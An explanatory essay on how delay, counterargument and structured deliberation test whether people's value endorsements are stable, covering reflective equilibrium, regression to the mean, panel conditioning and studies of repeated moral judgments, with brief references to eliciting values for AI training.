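# Deliberation and reflection as tests of whether value endorsements are stable

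## What does it mean to test whether a value endorsement is stable?

A value endorsement is a person's statement that some value is right, or wiser than another, for a given situation. Such statements do not always last. People who put honesty above tact may put tact first a week later, or after hearing a good argument, or after talking with strangers for an hour. Survey researchers have worried about this since the 1960s, mainly because they wanted to know whether the answers they collected reflected any actual opinion. Political scientists created events at which citizens discuss an issue before giving their view. Philosophers have long given weight to judgments that survive reflection. The best-known version of this idea is reflective equilibrium, the fit a person reaches between general principles and judgments about cases. More recently, people who collect the public's values to train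 AI systems have faced the same problem, since they must choose when to ask.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked a sample of Americans how ChatGPT should reply to difficult messages. In one message, a parent says their 10-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave. The values that participants put forward included instilling discipline and sparking curiosity. To instil discipline, the chatbot could advise the parent to set firm rules; to spark curiosity, it could suggest finding out what draws the boy to the computer.

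Suppose that Ruth, an imaginary participant, picks finding out. This is her first reaction, meaning her answer before any prompted reflection, counterargument or discussion. She might switch to firm rules a week later, after spending three evenings fighting with her daughter over a phone. She might instead switch on the spot, when an interviewer points out that a boy who follows only his interests may never learn the arithmetic those interests will later require. Or she might switch after a discussion with seven other people, in which she finds that six favour rules and hears a retired teacher describe how relieved some children are to have a timetable. Her new answer is the same each time, but a bad week, an argument and a group's disagreement are not equally good reasons to change one's mind.

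### Three tests

Each of these episodes corresponds to a procedure that researchers use.

- **Delay.** People answer the identical question again after days, weeks or longer, and the researchers do nothing in between.
- **Counterargument.** People read or hear a case against the value they chose and then answer again.
- **Structured deliberation.** People discuss the question with balanced information, a moderator and rules for taking turns, which free conversation lacks. When researchers survey a random sample before and after such a discussion, ideally alongside people who do not take part, the event is a deliberative poll.

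A value endorsement is stable to the degree that a person gives the same answer when asked again. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a psychology paper on why people fail to do what they intend, divides the durability of an attitude into persistence over time and resistance to challenge. We can test persistence by asking again after a delay, and resistance by presenting a counterargument. An attitude may have one without the other. Someone who has favoured firm rules for thirty years because nobody argued with him might give way at the first decent objection, and someone who answers every objection in a discussion might still gradually change her mind within a month.

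Structured deliberation is the hardest of the three to interpret because it combines several things that could each change participants' answers. They learn facts, hear other people's reasons, find out what the majority thinks, and spend much longer on the question than they otherwise would.

### Stable, popular and wise

Passing a test shows that an endorsement is stable, but it doesn't show that the endorsement is popular or wise. Each of these properties can occur without the others. This is easy to overlook, especially when most of the group agrees.

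Popular but unwise views are easy to find in history. In the middle of the twentieth century, for example, most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people.

An endorsement can be popular without being stable, but this is harder to see because totals hide it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose firm rules for the homework case, and 60 of the same 100 choose them a week later. In that week, 20 of the original 60 may have switched to finding out what draws the boy, while 20 of the other 40 switched to firm rules. The majority would be the same size even though 40 people had changed their minds. Only a study that follows individuals can detect this.

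A stable endorsement may reflect habit rather than wisdom. A father who does whatever his own father did will answer the homework question the same way every time, whatever the boy is like. People can also be consistent because they always read the question in an unintended way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in the ratings of chatbot replies that developers use to train the models. If a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" but the researcher meant "emotionally supportive", the ratings will be consistent but measure the wrong thing. Similarly, someone who takes "wiser" to mean "stricter" would easily pass a delay test.

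Wisdom can also occur without either of the other properties. Suppose one person in Ruth's group of eight suspects that something happened at school, and says that the parent should learn what is wrong before choosing any remedy. Nobody takes this up, and a week later she no longer mentions it. If her advice was the best guide to the situation, it is no worse because the group ignored it and she stopped raising it.

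Researchers can count a value's supporters and compare people's first and second answers, but they have no such direct measure of wisdom, so they have to define it before asking people to judge it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman give a definition that draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This might be because A made clear what was really important about B, or because A balanced B adequately against other things that matter.

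In rough outline, the parent in the homework case insists on discipline because it leads to achievement. The parent then notices that a curious child will work for hours without anyone forcing him, and achieves more. Curiosity does what discipline was meant to do, so the parent can stop choosing by discipline when motivation is the problem. Klingefjord and colleagues class a move from curiosity to a healthy family life as a shift of focus, because the parent has turned to a different good rather than found a better way to the old one.

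One advantage of the definition is that it needs no ultimate theory of morality. But it describes what a person *considers* wiser, and people can be wrong about that. A parent who learns to choose by obedience alone may feel no further need for patience, and may sincerely believe that obedience was what patience had been about. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on whether A (here, obedience) really did clarify or balance B (patience), and the parent's satisfaction cannot settle that.

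### What one sitting leaves out

The definition also takes time to satisfy, because "having learned to choose by A" and no longer needing B both require experience. In the 2024 study, the median participant finished in 15 minutes. Participants read short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. They had no chance to try curiosity on a reluctant child for a month and find out whether they missed discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues want more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. Their worry is fair, because a well-told story is most persuasive just after the reader has finished it.

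More generally, a single answer, however carefully obtained, doesn't show how much a person's answers would vary. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers picked these extreme cases because the scores disagreed, so they are weak evidence about the typical rater. But any one of these scores, seen alone, would have looked like an opinion. The first rater probably had no opinion about the greeting. A reader can fairly see the neutral reply as balanced or as evasive, and the second rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

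The obvious way to test whether an endorsement is stable is to ask again, but a changed answer doesn't show why it changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from further reflection, from arbitrary ones that come from tiredness or wandering attention. Both kinds of change often look the same in the record of choices.

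### Why a before-and-after study needs a control group

Survey answers change between rounds even when nobody has reflected. The simplest cause is random error. Suppose 100 people have settled views on the homework case, and each has a one-in-ten chance in each round of misreading the question or clicking the wrong button. On average, nine will slip only in the first round and nine only in the second, so 18 people will appear to have changed their minds when none of them did.

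Slips of this kind tend to cancel out in the total, but not when a researcher selects people based on their first answer. Suppose 100 people rate their view on a scale from 0 (firm rules) to 100 (find out what draws the boy). Everyone's real view is 50, but on any given day each person is equally likely to report 40 or 60. The researcher picks the fifty or so who said 60 and shows them the case for firm rules. A week later, about half of them say 60 again and half say 40, so the group's average has dropped ten points to 50. The researcher will probably credit the argument, but the average would have dropped just as much if the group had read nothing.

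This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first measurements to come back closer to the average. If the spread of answers is the same in both rounds, and the two rounds are related in a straight-line way, the expected second answer is

average + *r* × (first answer − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the rounds. With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.7, people who first answered 90 will come back at about 78. The lower the correlation, the larger the fall, so the effect is worst for the hesitant, half-formed opinions that reflection might be expected to improve. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

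Regression to the mean can look convincingly like social influence. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, had 13 students rate 280 photographs of faces for attractiveness, and rate them again half an hour later. Earlier experiments had shown participants a group rating after each face and found that second ratings moved towards it, which looked like conformity. Yu and Chen told their students that a group rating existed but never displayed it. The second ratings still moved towards the group ratings, and the standard analysis found the effect highly significant. This happened because the computer was more likely to assign a higher group rating to a face with a low first rating, since there was more room above it, and low ratings tend to rise on a second try. When the researchers compared faces with matching first ratings, the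 effect disappeared. Thirteen students are enough to show that the method can find conformity where there is none, though they would be too few to support a claim about human nature.

Panel conditioning, a change in people's answers that comes from having taken an earlier survey, is a different problem because the change may be real. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, describe a theory in which a survey gets people thinking about a subject, they discuss it with friends or follow it in the news, and they have a firmer view by the next round. Ruth might well mention the homework question at dinner, and a study of delay would then include some unplanned reflection.

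It is unclear how often this happens. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some items of that American survey, while Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little sign of it in the Center's own panel. In the Australian data that Pennay and colleagues analysed, people's answers were almost as likely to become less consistent over repeated rounds as more consistent. Repetition can also make opinions look firmer than they are. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, warn that people who recognise a question and remember their previous answer may introduce error. One plausible form of this error is repeating the old answer to save effort.

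A control group deals with most of this. It consists of comparable people who answer the same questions at the same times, without the reflection or discussion under study. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people into two groups of 100, and 40 people in each group at first favour finding out what draws the boy. One group then deliberates, and its support rises to 60. Support in the other group rises to 50, perhaps because the first survey set people thinking, or because a newspaper ran a story about homework that week. The best estimate of the discussion's own effect is the ten-point difference between the groups. Sanders (2012) used a comparison of this kind in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* to judge how a three-day event had changed the views of European citizens.

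If researchers study only people with extreme first answers, the control group's first answers must be equally extreme, or regression to the mean will distort the comparison. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) noted that people in the control groups of alcohol trials commonly cut down their drinking too, and tested whether regression to the mean explained part of the drop.

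The same comparison matters when endorsements survive. If 80 out of 100 people keep their answer after a counterargument, but only 82 out of 100 keep theirs when asked again without one, the counterargument had almost no effect. Most of the switching is the ordinary variation that appears when people answer the same question twice.

Even a well-chosen control group can show that a discussion changed people's opinions without showing what in the discussion changed them. *Change for the better*, a paper on deliberation and political theory, argues that a change of opinion is no reason to call the new opinion better unless it came about in the right way. Ruth may have come to favor firm rules because of what the retired teacher said about timetables, or because she was tired of being outnumbered, and the survey would record the same change in either case.

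## Why would surviving reflection be a sign of wisdom?

Philosophers who trust reflection usually do so because it can remove mistakes. People judge badly when they are frightened, rushed, ignorant of the facts or likely to profit from a particular answer. Suppose Ruth learns much more about the boy and, on a calm evening, still thinks his parent should find out what draws him to the computer. Her answer is then unlikely to have come from a bad week. It could still be wrong, since calm and well-informed people disagree about how to raise children.

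### Which judgments count

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) was an early attempt to say which moral judgments deserve trust. Rawls looked for moral principles that would yield the judgments sensible people already make, and he began by describing those people. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, is always willing to reconsider, and can weigh other people's interests as carefully as his own. Rawls deliberately left out the judge's moral opinions. He meant to use those opinions as evidence for principles, and his argument would have been circular if he had admitted only judges who already accepted the principles.

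Even a competent judge has off days, so he added seven requirements for the judgment itself. Ruth's first reaction meets only some of them.

| Requirement | Ruth's first reaction to the homework case |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the answer | Passes |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Passes, unless she is defending how she treats her own daughter |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one | Fails if the researchers invented the parent |
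| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a hearing | Fails, because nobody has heard from the boy |
| The judge feels certain | Only Ruth knows |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | Unknown until someone asks again |
| The judge does not reach the answer by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles | Passes, unless she worked it out from a moral theory; an everyday rule such as "keep your promises" is allowed |

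Stability is therefore part of Rawls's original definition of a considered judgment. His reason was that we can't have much confidence in a judgment if competent people disagree about it. But this treats one person's consistency over time and agreement between people as the same thing. If a third of competent judges favour firm rules, a third favour finding out what draws the boy, and the rest can't decide, none of their judgments counts as considered, including any that are right. The woman in Ruth's group who alone suspected trouble at school would not have had a considered judgment, however good her advice was.

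In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) gives a shorter list that doesn't mention agreement. He excludes judgments that people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments are made in conditions where the usual excuses for a mistake do not apply.

Each of these filters can also throw out a good judgment. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, points out that outrage may detect gross wrongdoing better than calm does. The filter for hesitation seems to me the most doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If we keep only his confident judgments, we are left with the far-right ones. A test of stability would probably do the same, because hesitant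 answers are the most likely to change when someone asks again.

### Fitting principles to cases

Considered judgments can conflict, and people need some way of deciding which to give up. Nelson Goodman dealt with a similar problem in logic in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. As Norman Daniels explains in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman thought that we justify rules of inference by checking them against the particular inferences we accept, and correct those inferences by checking them against the rules. For example, a gambler who has seen a roulette wheel stop on red five times may feel that black is due, which conflicts with the rule that one spin does not affect the next. The gambler has to give up the feeling because the rule accounts for so many other inferences about coins, dice and cards that the gambler accepts.

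Rawls applied this mutual adjustment to ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium. Philosophers now distinguish a narrow version, in which people fit principles to their judgments about cases, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles and any other relevant knowledge.

Ruth could try the narrow version in an evening. Suppose she is calm and confident about three judgments. The parent in the homework case should find out what draws the boy to the computer before setting any rules. A parent should make an eight-year-old brush her teeth even if she hates it. And Ruth's employer would be wrong to watch her screen all day to keep her working.

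1. She looks for a principle behind these judgments and tries "never force people to do what they could come to want to do". It fits the homework case and the employer. It doesn't fit the toothbrush, because an eight-year-old could come to want clean teeth.
2. She is surer about the toothbrush than about the principle, so she changes the principle: "force people only for their own good, and only if waiting would do them lasting harm". Tooth decay is lasting harm. The employer is not acting for Ruth's good, so watching her screen is still wrong.
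3. She tries a variation in which the boy is already a year behind in arithmetic. The new principle now favours a compulsory homework hour, which conflicts with her judgment that finding out should come before any rules. This time she trusts the principle more, and she revises the judgment. The parent should find out what draws the boy, but should not wait for the answer if he is falling badly behind.

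She added a condition to her first reaction, and her principle and her judgments now fit each other, at least for these cases. A survey that offered only "firm rules" and "find out what draws him" would miss the added condition and record that she had either kept her first reaction or abandoned it.

Narrow reflection can lead people to conclusions they did not expect. Daniels gives the example of people who think rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some of them notice that everyone ages but people do not change race. A rule that treats the old differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it applies throughout everyone's life. They may conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

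But the father who does whatever his own father did can also reach a narrow equilibrium. His principle is that children need firm rules, and his judgments about cases all agree with it, so he has nothing to revise. We can't choose between his equilibrium and Ruth's by narrow reflection alone.

In the wide version, each would have to consider the best arguments for the other's principle. They would also draw on what Daniels calls background theories, such as psychology or an account of what a person is. Ruth might meet the argument that parents are trustees for the adult their child will become, who may be grateful for habits the child resisted. She might look for research on whether children keep up routines after their parents stop enforcing them. If children usually do, she might come to favour firm rules from the start. Rawls accepted that such reflection could radically change a person's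 sense of justice, but he doubted that anyone could complete it, since nobody can examine every possible view and every argument for it.

Daniels adds an independence constraint to avoid counting the same judgment twice. Suppose Ruth's only reason for believing that rules destroy curiosity is her conviction that the boy should not face rules. Her theory about curiosity then gives that conviction no extra support, even though the two fit together. A study of other children could support the conviction, because its results would not depend on what she thinks about this boy.

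Most philosophers now use "reflective equilibrium" to mean the wide version. Brophy (2025) recommends this version as a framework for aligning language models in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*.

### What a better-informed person would want

Reflective equilibrium begins with the judgments of actual people, faults included, while other philosophers start from an imaginary person who is better placed to judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

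Later accounts replace the neutral observer with an improved version of the person concerned. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which of a person's desires would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

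In Railton's theory, the informed self advises the actual self and need not recommend what he would do himself. Michael Smith argued similarly in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that our reasons depend on what we would want ourselves to do in our actual circumstances if we were fully rational. A perfectly patient Ruth might coax her daughter through an hour of fractions. But knowing that the actual Ruth loses her temper after ten minutes, she might advise her to set a timetable and leave the room.

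On theories like these, being right is almost the same thing as surviving reflection, provided that the reflection includes all the relevant facts. No experiment comes close to supplying all of them, and a person who learns only some may move further from the fully informed answer. If Ruth learns that the boy is behind in arithmetic, she may switch to firm rules. If she also learned that other children were bullying him, she might switch back.

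David Sobel doubted that a fully informed self is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that to compare two lives properly we would have to know what each is like from the inside, and that someone who remembers other lives can't know some lives in this way. For example, part of the experience of growing up in an isolated religious community is never having known anything else. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why we should defer to a fully informed self. Anyone who had absorbed all that information might have become so different from us that we could reasonably ignore their preferences.

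I think these objections succeed against full information but do much less damage to better information. Ruth would still be recognisably Ruth if she had raised three reluctant schoolboys, and most people would want to hear what she had to say. She would not need to have lived every possible life to compare two ways of handling homework. If defenders rely only on better information, they still have a reason to trust some changes of mind more than others, but they no longer have a final standard of what is right.

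### Can reflection tidy up a prejudice?

Brandt was also a sharp critic of reflective equilibrium. He argued that nobody has shown that great confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. If our initial beliefs have no credibility, making them fit together doesn't give them any, just as making a novel consistent doesn't make it true.

Peter Singer made a related argument about the trolley problem, a pair of cases in which killing one person would save several others from a runaway trolley. Most people would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, but far fewer would push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Singer suggests that we evolved a strong emotional reaction to killing with our own hands because our ancestors could kill that way, whereas diverting a trolley became possible only very recently. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long ago a way of killing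 became possible. If he is right, the judgment against pushing may survive any amount of discussion simply because the emotion is so strong.

Defenders reply that these criticisms apply mainly to the narrow version. Singer's evolutionary story is itself a background theory, and people who find it convincing can revise their judgments about the footbridge. Daniels adds that Brandt's alternative has the same weakness. The desires he would expose to facts and logic come from the same society that supposedly corrupted our moral judgments, and facts and logic alone won't remove its influence. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we have little choice but to rely on human judgment, because we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts.

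Singer objects that if this defence lets people accept every criticism as one more thing to reflect on, their method is close to vacuous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concedes much of this but points out that people who use the method may not decide in advance that a class of judgments is beyond question or should be excluded.

Scanlon's answer seems adequate as a defence of how philosophers work, but it gives less reason to hope that the answers that survive an afternoon's discussion are wise. Wide reflection corrects a prejudice only if the person meets the argument that would expose it and takes that argument seriously. A group of eight people who share an assumption about boys and computers may never hear it questioned.

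According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments some weight because people can achieve coherence by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. For example, a parent with an elegant theory of discipline may stop noticing that her son is miserable. Alice Baderin similarly argues for using the public's judgments about cases because philosophers' own judgments have already adapted to their theories.

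### Unreasonable and accidental resting places

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise the case of someone who believes that morality requires killing people at random. Such a person could be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain. The belief would then count as a considered judgment, and the person might build a consistent set of principles around it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this person with a scientist who has an unshakeable commitment to creationism. We don't blame scientific method for that scientist's conclusions. Scanlon goes further, arguing that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that their conclusions are justified. He says we should retrace the steps, find where their reflection parted from ours, and ask who made the better decision there. This is sensible advice, but following it requires our own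 moral judgment, and by then the fact that the belief survived someone's reflection contributes little to our assessment of it.

People with ordinary beliefs may also end up in different places by accident. Rawls admitted that where we come to rest might depend on the judgments we start from or the course of reflection itself. Suppose Ruth would settle on firm rules if she heard the retired teacher first, and on finding out if she heard a child psychologist first. Each answer would feel like the result of careful thought, and each might survive every later challenge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an internet forum, raises the possibility that a person's conclusions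 never settle and keep changing as they revisit arguments.

Knowing about these effects helps us guard against them. Researchers could let half the participants hear the teacher first and the other half hear the psychologist first. If the two halves give very different final answers, the order strongly influenced them. If they give the same answers, we can rule out an effect of order, but not a prejudice that both halves share.

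### What formal models find

Philosophers have recently begun to study these questions with computer models. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences, some of which imply others. An imaginary agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. A formula gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

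score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or denies its initial commitments, but not when it adds new ones. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to one.

The agent begins with some commitments and picks the theory that gives the best score. It then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the best score. It repeats these two steps until the theory and commitments stop changing.

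Changing the weights can change which judgments survive, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ruth can either keep all her original judgments, with scores of 0.6 for account, 0.9 for systematicity and 1 for faithfulness, or revise one of them, with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, keeping them scores 0.80 and revising scores 0.90, so she revises. If she cares much more about faithfulness, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, keeping them scores 0.95 and revising scores 0.75, so she keeps them. The only difference between the two cases is how reluctant she is to change her mind.

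Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during this process and that the process always stops. It stops because there are only finitely many combinations and the agent moves only to improve its score, but it does not always stop at the best combination available. Their simulations also show that adjustment can improve an agent's commitments, for example by removing hidden contradictions. But the formula does not measure whether a commitment is morally right, so an agent that begins with a commitment to random killing will also reach a stopping point.

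If different people reflected their way to the same view from different starting points, that would be a stronger sign of wisdom than one person's view surviving reflection. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, yet it is surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of them. In other simulations, agents end up closer together than they began but don't all reach the same view. The agents are simplified, so we can't infer from these results how often real people converge, but the results do show that disagreement after reflection need not mean that somebody reflected badly.

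### How much should survival change our minds?

We can state the case for trusting survivors more exactly with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Here "wise" means that the endorsement really is a good guide to the situation, whatever the person thinks of it. Let *p* be the probability that an endorsement is wise before the test, *w* the share of wise endorsements that survive the test, and *u* the share of unwise ones that survive. Then

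probability that a survivor is wise = *pw* ÷ (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

If 100 of 200 endorsements are wise, *p* is 0.5. If 90 of the wise endorsements and 60 of the unwise ones survive reflection, 90 of the 150 survivors, or 60%, are wise. This percentage depends on the two survival rates.

| Wise endorsements that survive | Unwise endorsements that survive | Chance that a survivor is wise | Chance that an abandoned endorsement was wise |
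|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |

Surviving reflection is evidence of wisdom only if wise endorsements survive more often than unwise ones, however many survive overall. Singer's account of the footbridge case implies that the two survive equally often there, because the emotion would protect the judgment whether or not it was correct.

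Entrenched error, the bottom row, is more plausible than it may look. Rawls's competent judge is always willing to reconsider, whereas a dogmatist never is. If open-minded people tend to start with wiser views, those views may also be the ones that a clever but mistaken argument changes most easily. A researcher who kept only the views that survived reflection would then be selecting for dogmatism.

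Even in the favourable top row, passing the test raises the probability that an endorsement is wise only from 50% to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. Passing is weak evidence because most endorsements pass. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the same survival rates, passing raises a 20% chance of being wise to only about 27%.

Passing several tests can be stronger evidence of wisdom than passing one. Each pass in the top row multiplies the odds of wisdom by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so an endorsement that starts at even odds and passes five such tests has about an 88% chance of being wise. This assumes the tests are independent once we know whether the endorsement is wise. Five versions of the same counterargument are not independent, because someone who has an answer to one can use it against the other four.

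Nobody can measure these survival rates directly for moral questions, since that would require knowing which endorsements are wise. Researchers can get indirect evidence from questions with checkable answers, such as estimates and logic puzzles, by testing whether correct answers survive discussion more often than incorrect ones. They can also study what changes people's minds. If the order of the speakers or the size of the majority sways Ruth as easily as a good reason does, her final answer deserves little more trust than her first.

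## Do people give the same moral answer when asked again later?

People usually give the same moral answer when asked again, at least over a week or two, but their answers are much less stable on hard questions than on easy ones. The evidence comes mainly from studies that ask people the same question again after a delay. The results are hard to interpret because people can switch answers without changing their minds, and can repeat an answer they never held very firmly.

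### The same dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In one, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw it towards a sixth. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, with 4 meaning "neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again. The researchers had changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

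In 49% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by about two points on average. About half of these shifts were changes of degree, such as from "definitely should" to something milder. But in 14% of cases the participant crossed the midpoint, switching between thinking that the person should act and thinking that they should not. These reversals covered more than half the scale on average. They were most common, at 20%, for a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one, and least common, at 8%, for the surgeon dilemma.

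The reversals came from many participants, not just a fickle minority. About 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma and 16% on two. These figures are close to the roughly 40%, 40% and 16% expected if everyone had the same one-in-seven chance of reversing on each dilemma.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated the correlation between first and second ratings separately for each dilemma, and it averaged 0.66. They report that Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in 2017, when they asked people for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas and repeated the questions at least eight days later. Helzer and colleagues called their participants highly consistent, but they had correlated each person's average across the five dilemmas. Someone who switched from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another would have looked perfectly consistent, so the two figures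 match partly by coincidence. A person's average may be a fair guide to whether they generally favour sacrificing one to save five, but their answer to a single dilemma is a poorer guide to how they will answer it a week later.

### Did they have reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with those for other moral questionnaires, including one that asks how far people agree with short general statements about matters such as fairness and loyalty. One team had found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for that questionnaire, and another had found 0.46 to 0.75. Answers to the dilemmas were not unusually unstable by that standard, so the strangeness of the dilemmas may not explain why people's answers changed. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in their scales and delays.

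Growing confidence did not explain the changes either. If people had become more confident, their second ratings should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the shifts that stayed on one side of the midpoint went in that direction.

Participants may have changed their ratings because they thought again and found a reason to, which is the most important possibility here. If so, the change should last. To test this, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round after another six to eight days. People who had changed their rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. A scale of open-minded thinking did not predict who changed, and two other tests of reflectiveness predicted reversals only weakly and in opposite directions.

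Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study. About 16% said that doing so had changed their mind on at least one dilemma. These people accounted for about 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds, roughly what would be expected from a random 16% of participants. Their reports may be wrong, since people often misjudge when or why they changed their minds. The researchers accept that their tests can't exclude reasoned changes, and suggest giving people arguments between rounds. Still, the ratings show little sign that a week of ordinary life prompted much productive reflection.

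### Easy and hard pairs of patients

Researchers who want AI systems to follow people's moral preferences often ask people to choose between two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make the same choices when asked again. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to disguise the repetition. The two studies were small, with usable data from 19 and 52 participants.

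The larger study included both easy and hard pairs of patients. In one easy pair, 99.7% of choices favoured a patient who would gain 20 years of life, had an elderly dependant and would be able to work 30 hours a week over one who would gain 10 years, had no dependants and would not be able to work. In one hard pair, choices split 53 to 47 between a patient who would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney, and one who would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three.

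For each pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of showings in which a person picked the patient he or she chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 out of 10 showings was 80% stable. Average stability was at least 99% on each of the three easy pairs. On the three hard pairs it was between 86% and 88%, so people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put that rate at 10 to 18% for disputed pairs. Only five of the 52 people made their usual choice every time on all six pairs.

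Accidental clicks probably explain little of this. After each choice, a window named the patient who was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back, which they did on fewer than 2% of trials. They weren't rushing either, since on the hard pair described above they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on answers that matched it.

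A better explanation is that the two patients seemed almost equally deserving. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, and used these weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores were, the less stable the participant's answers were. Some of these participants may have been indifferent, but the survey had no option for a tie. If Ruth thinks two patients have equally good claims, she can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without contradicting herself.

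This makes stability hard to use as a test of a person's judgment. Near-perfect stability on an easy pair shows mainly that the pair was easy, and most people waver on the questions where we would most like to know whom to trust.

One of the paper's results makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers built statistical models of participants' choices and used them to predict the answer to every possible pair. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The gap is small partly because each same-person model used a single session, which gives less data and a noisier model, whereas the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions. Even an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule throughout agreed with itself only 89% of the time.

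### Switching without a change of mind

In the homework example, a one-in-ten chance of a slip made 18 people in 100 seem to change their minds. A steady leaning can have the same effect. Suppose Ruth finds it hard to choose between two patients but leans towards patient A. Each day she has a 90% chance of choosing A and a 10% chance of choosing B, depending on which details she notices. If a researcher asks her on two different days, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ, although her leaning never changes.

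By Boerstler and colleagues' measure, however, she is only 10% unstable, because she departs from her usual choice one time in ten. If *p* is the chance that she gives her usual answer, the chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of giving one's usual answer | Departures from the usual answer | Paired askings with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
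| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

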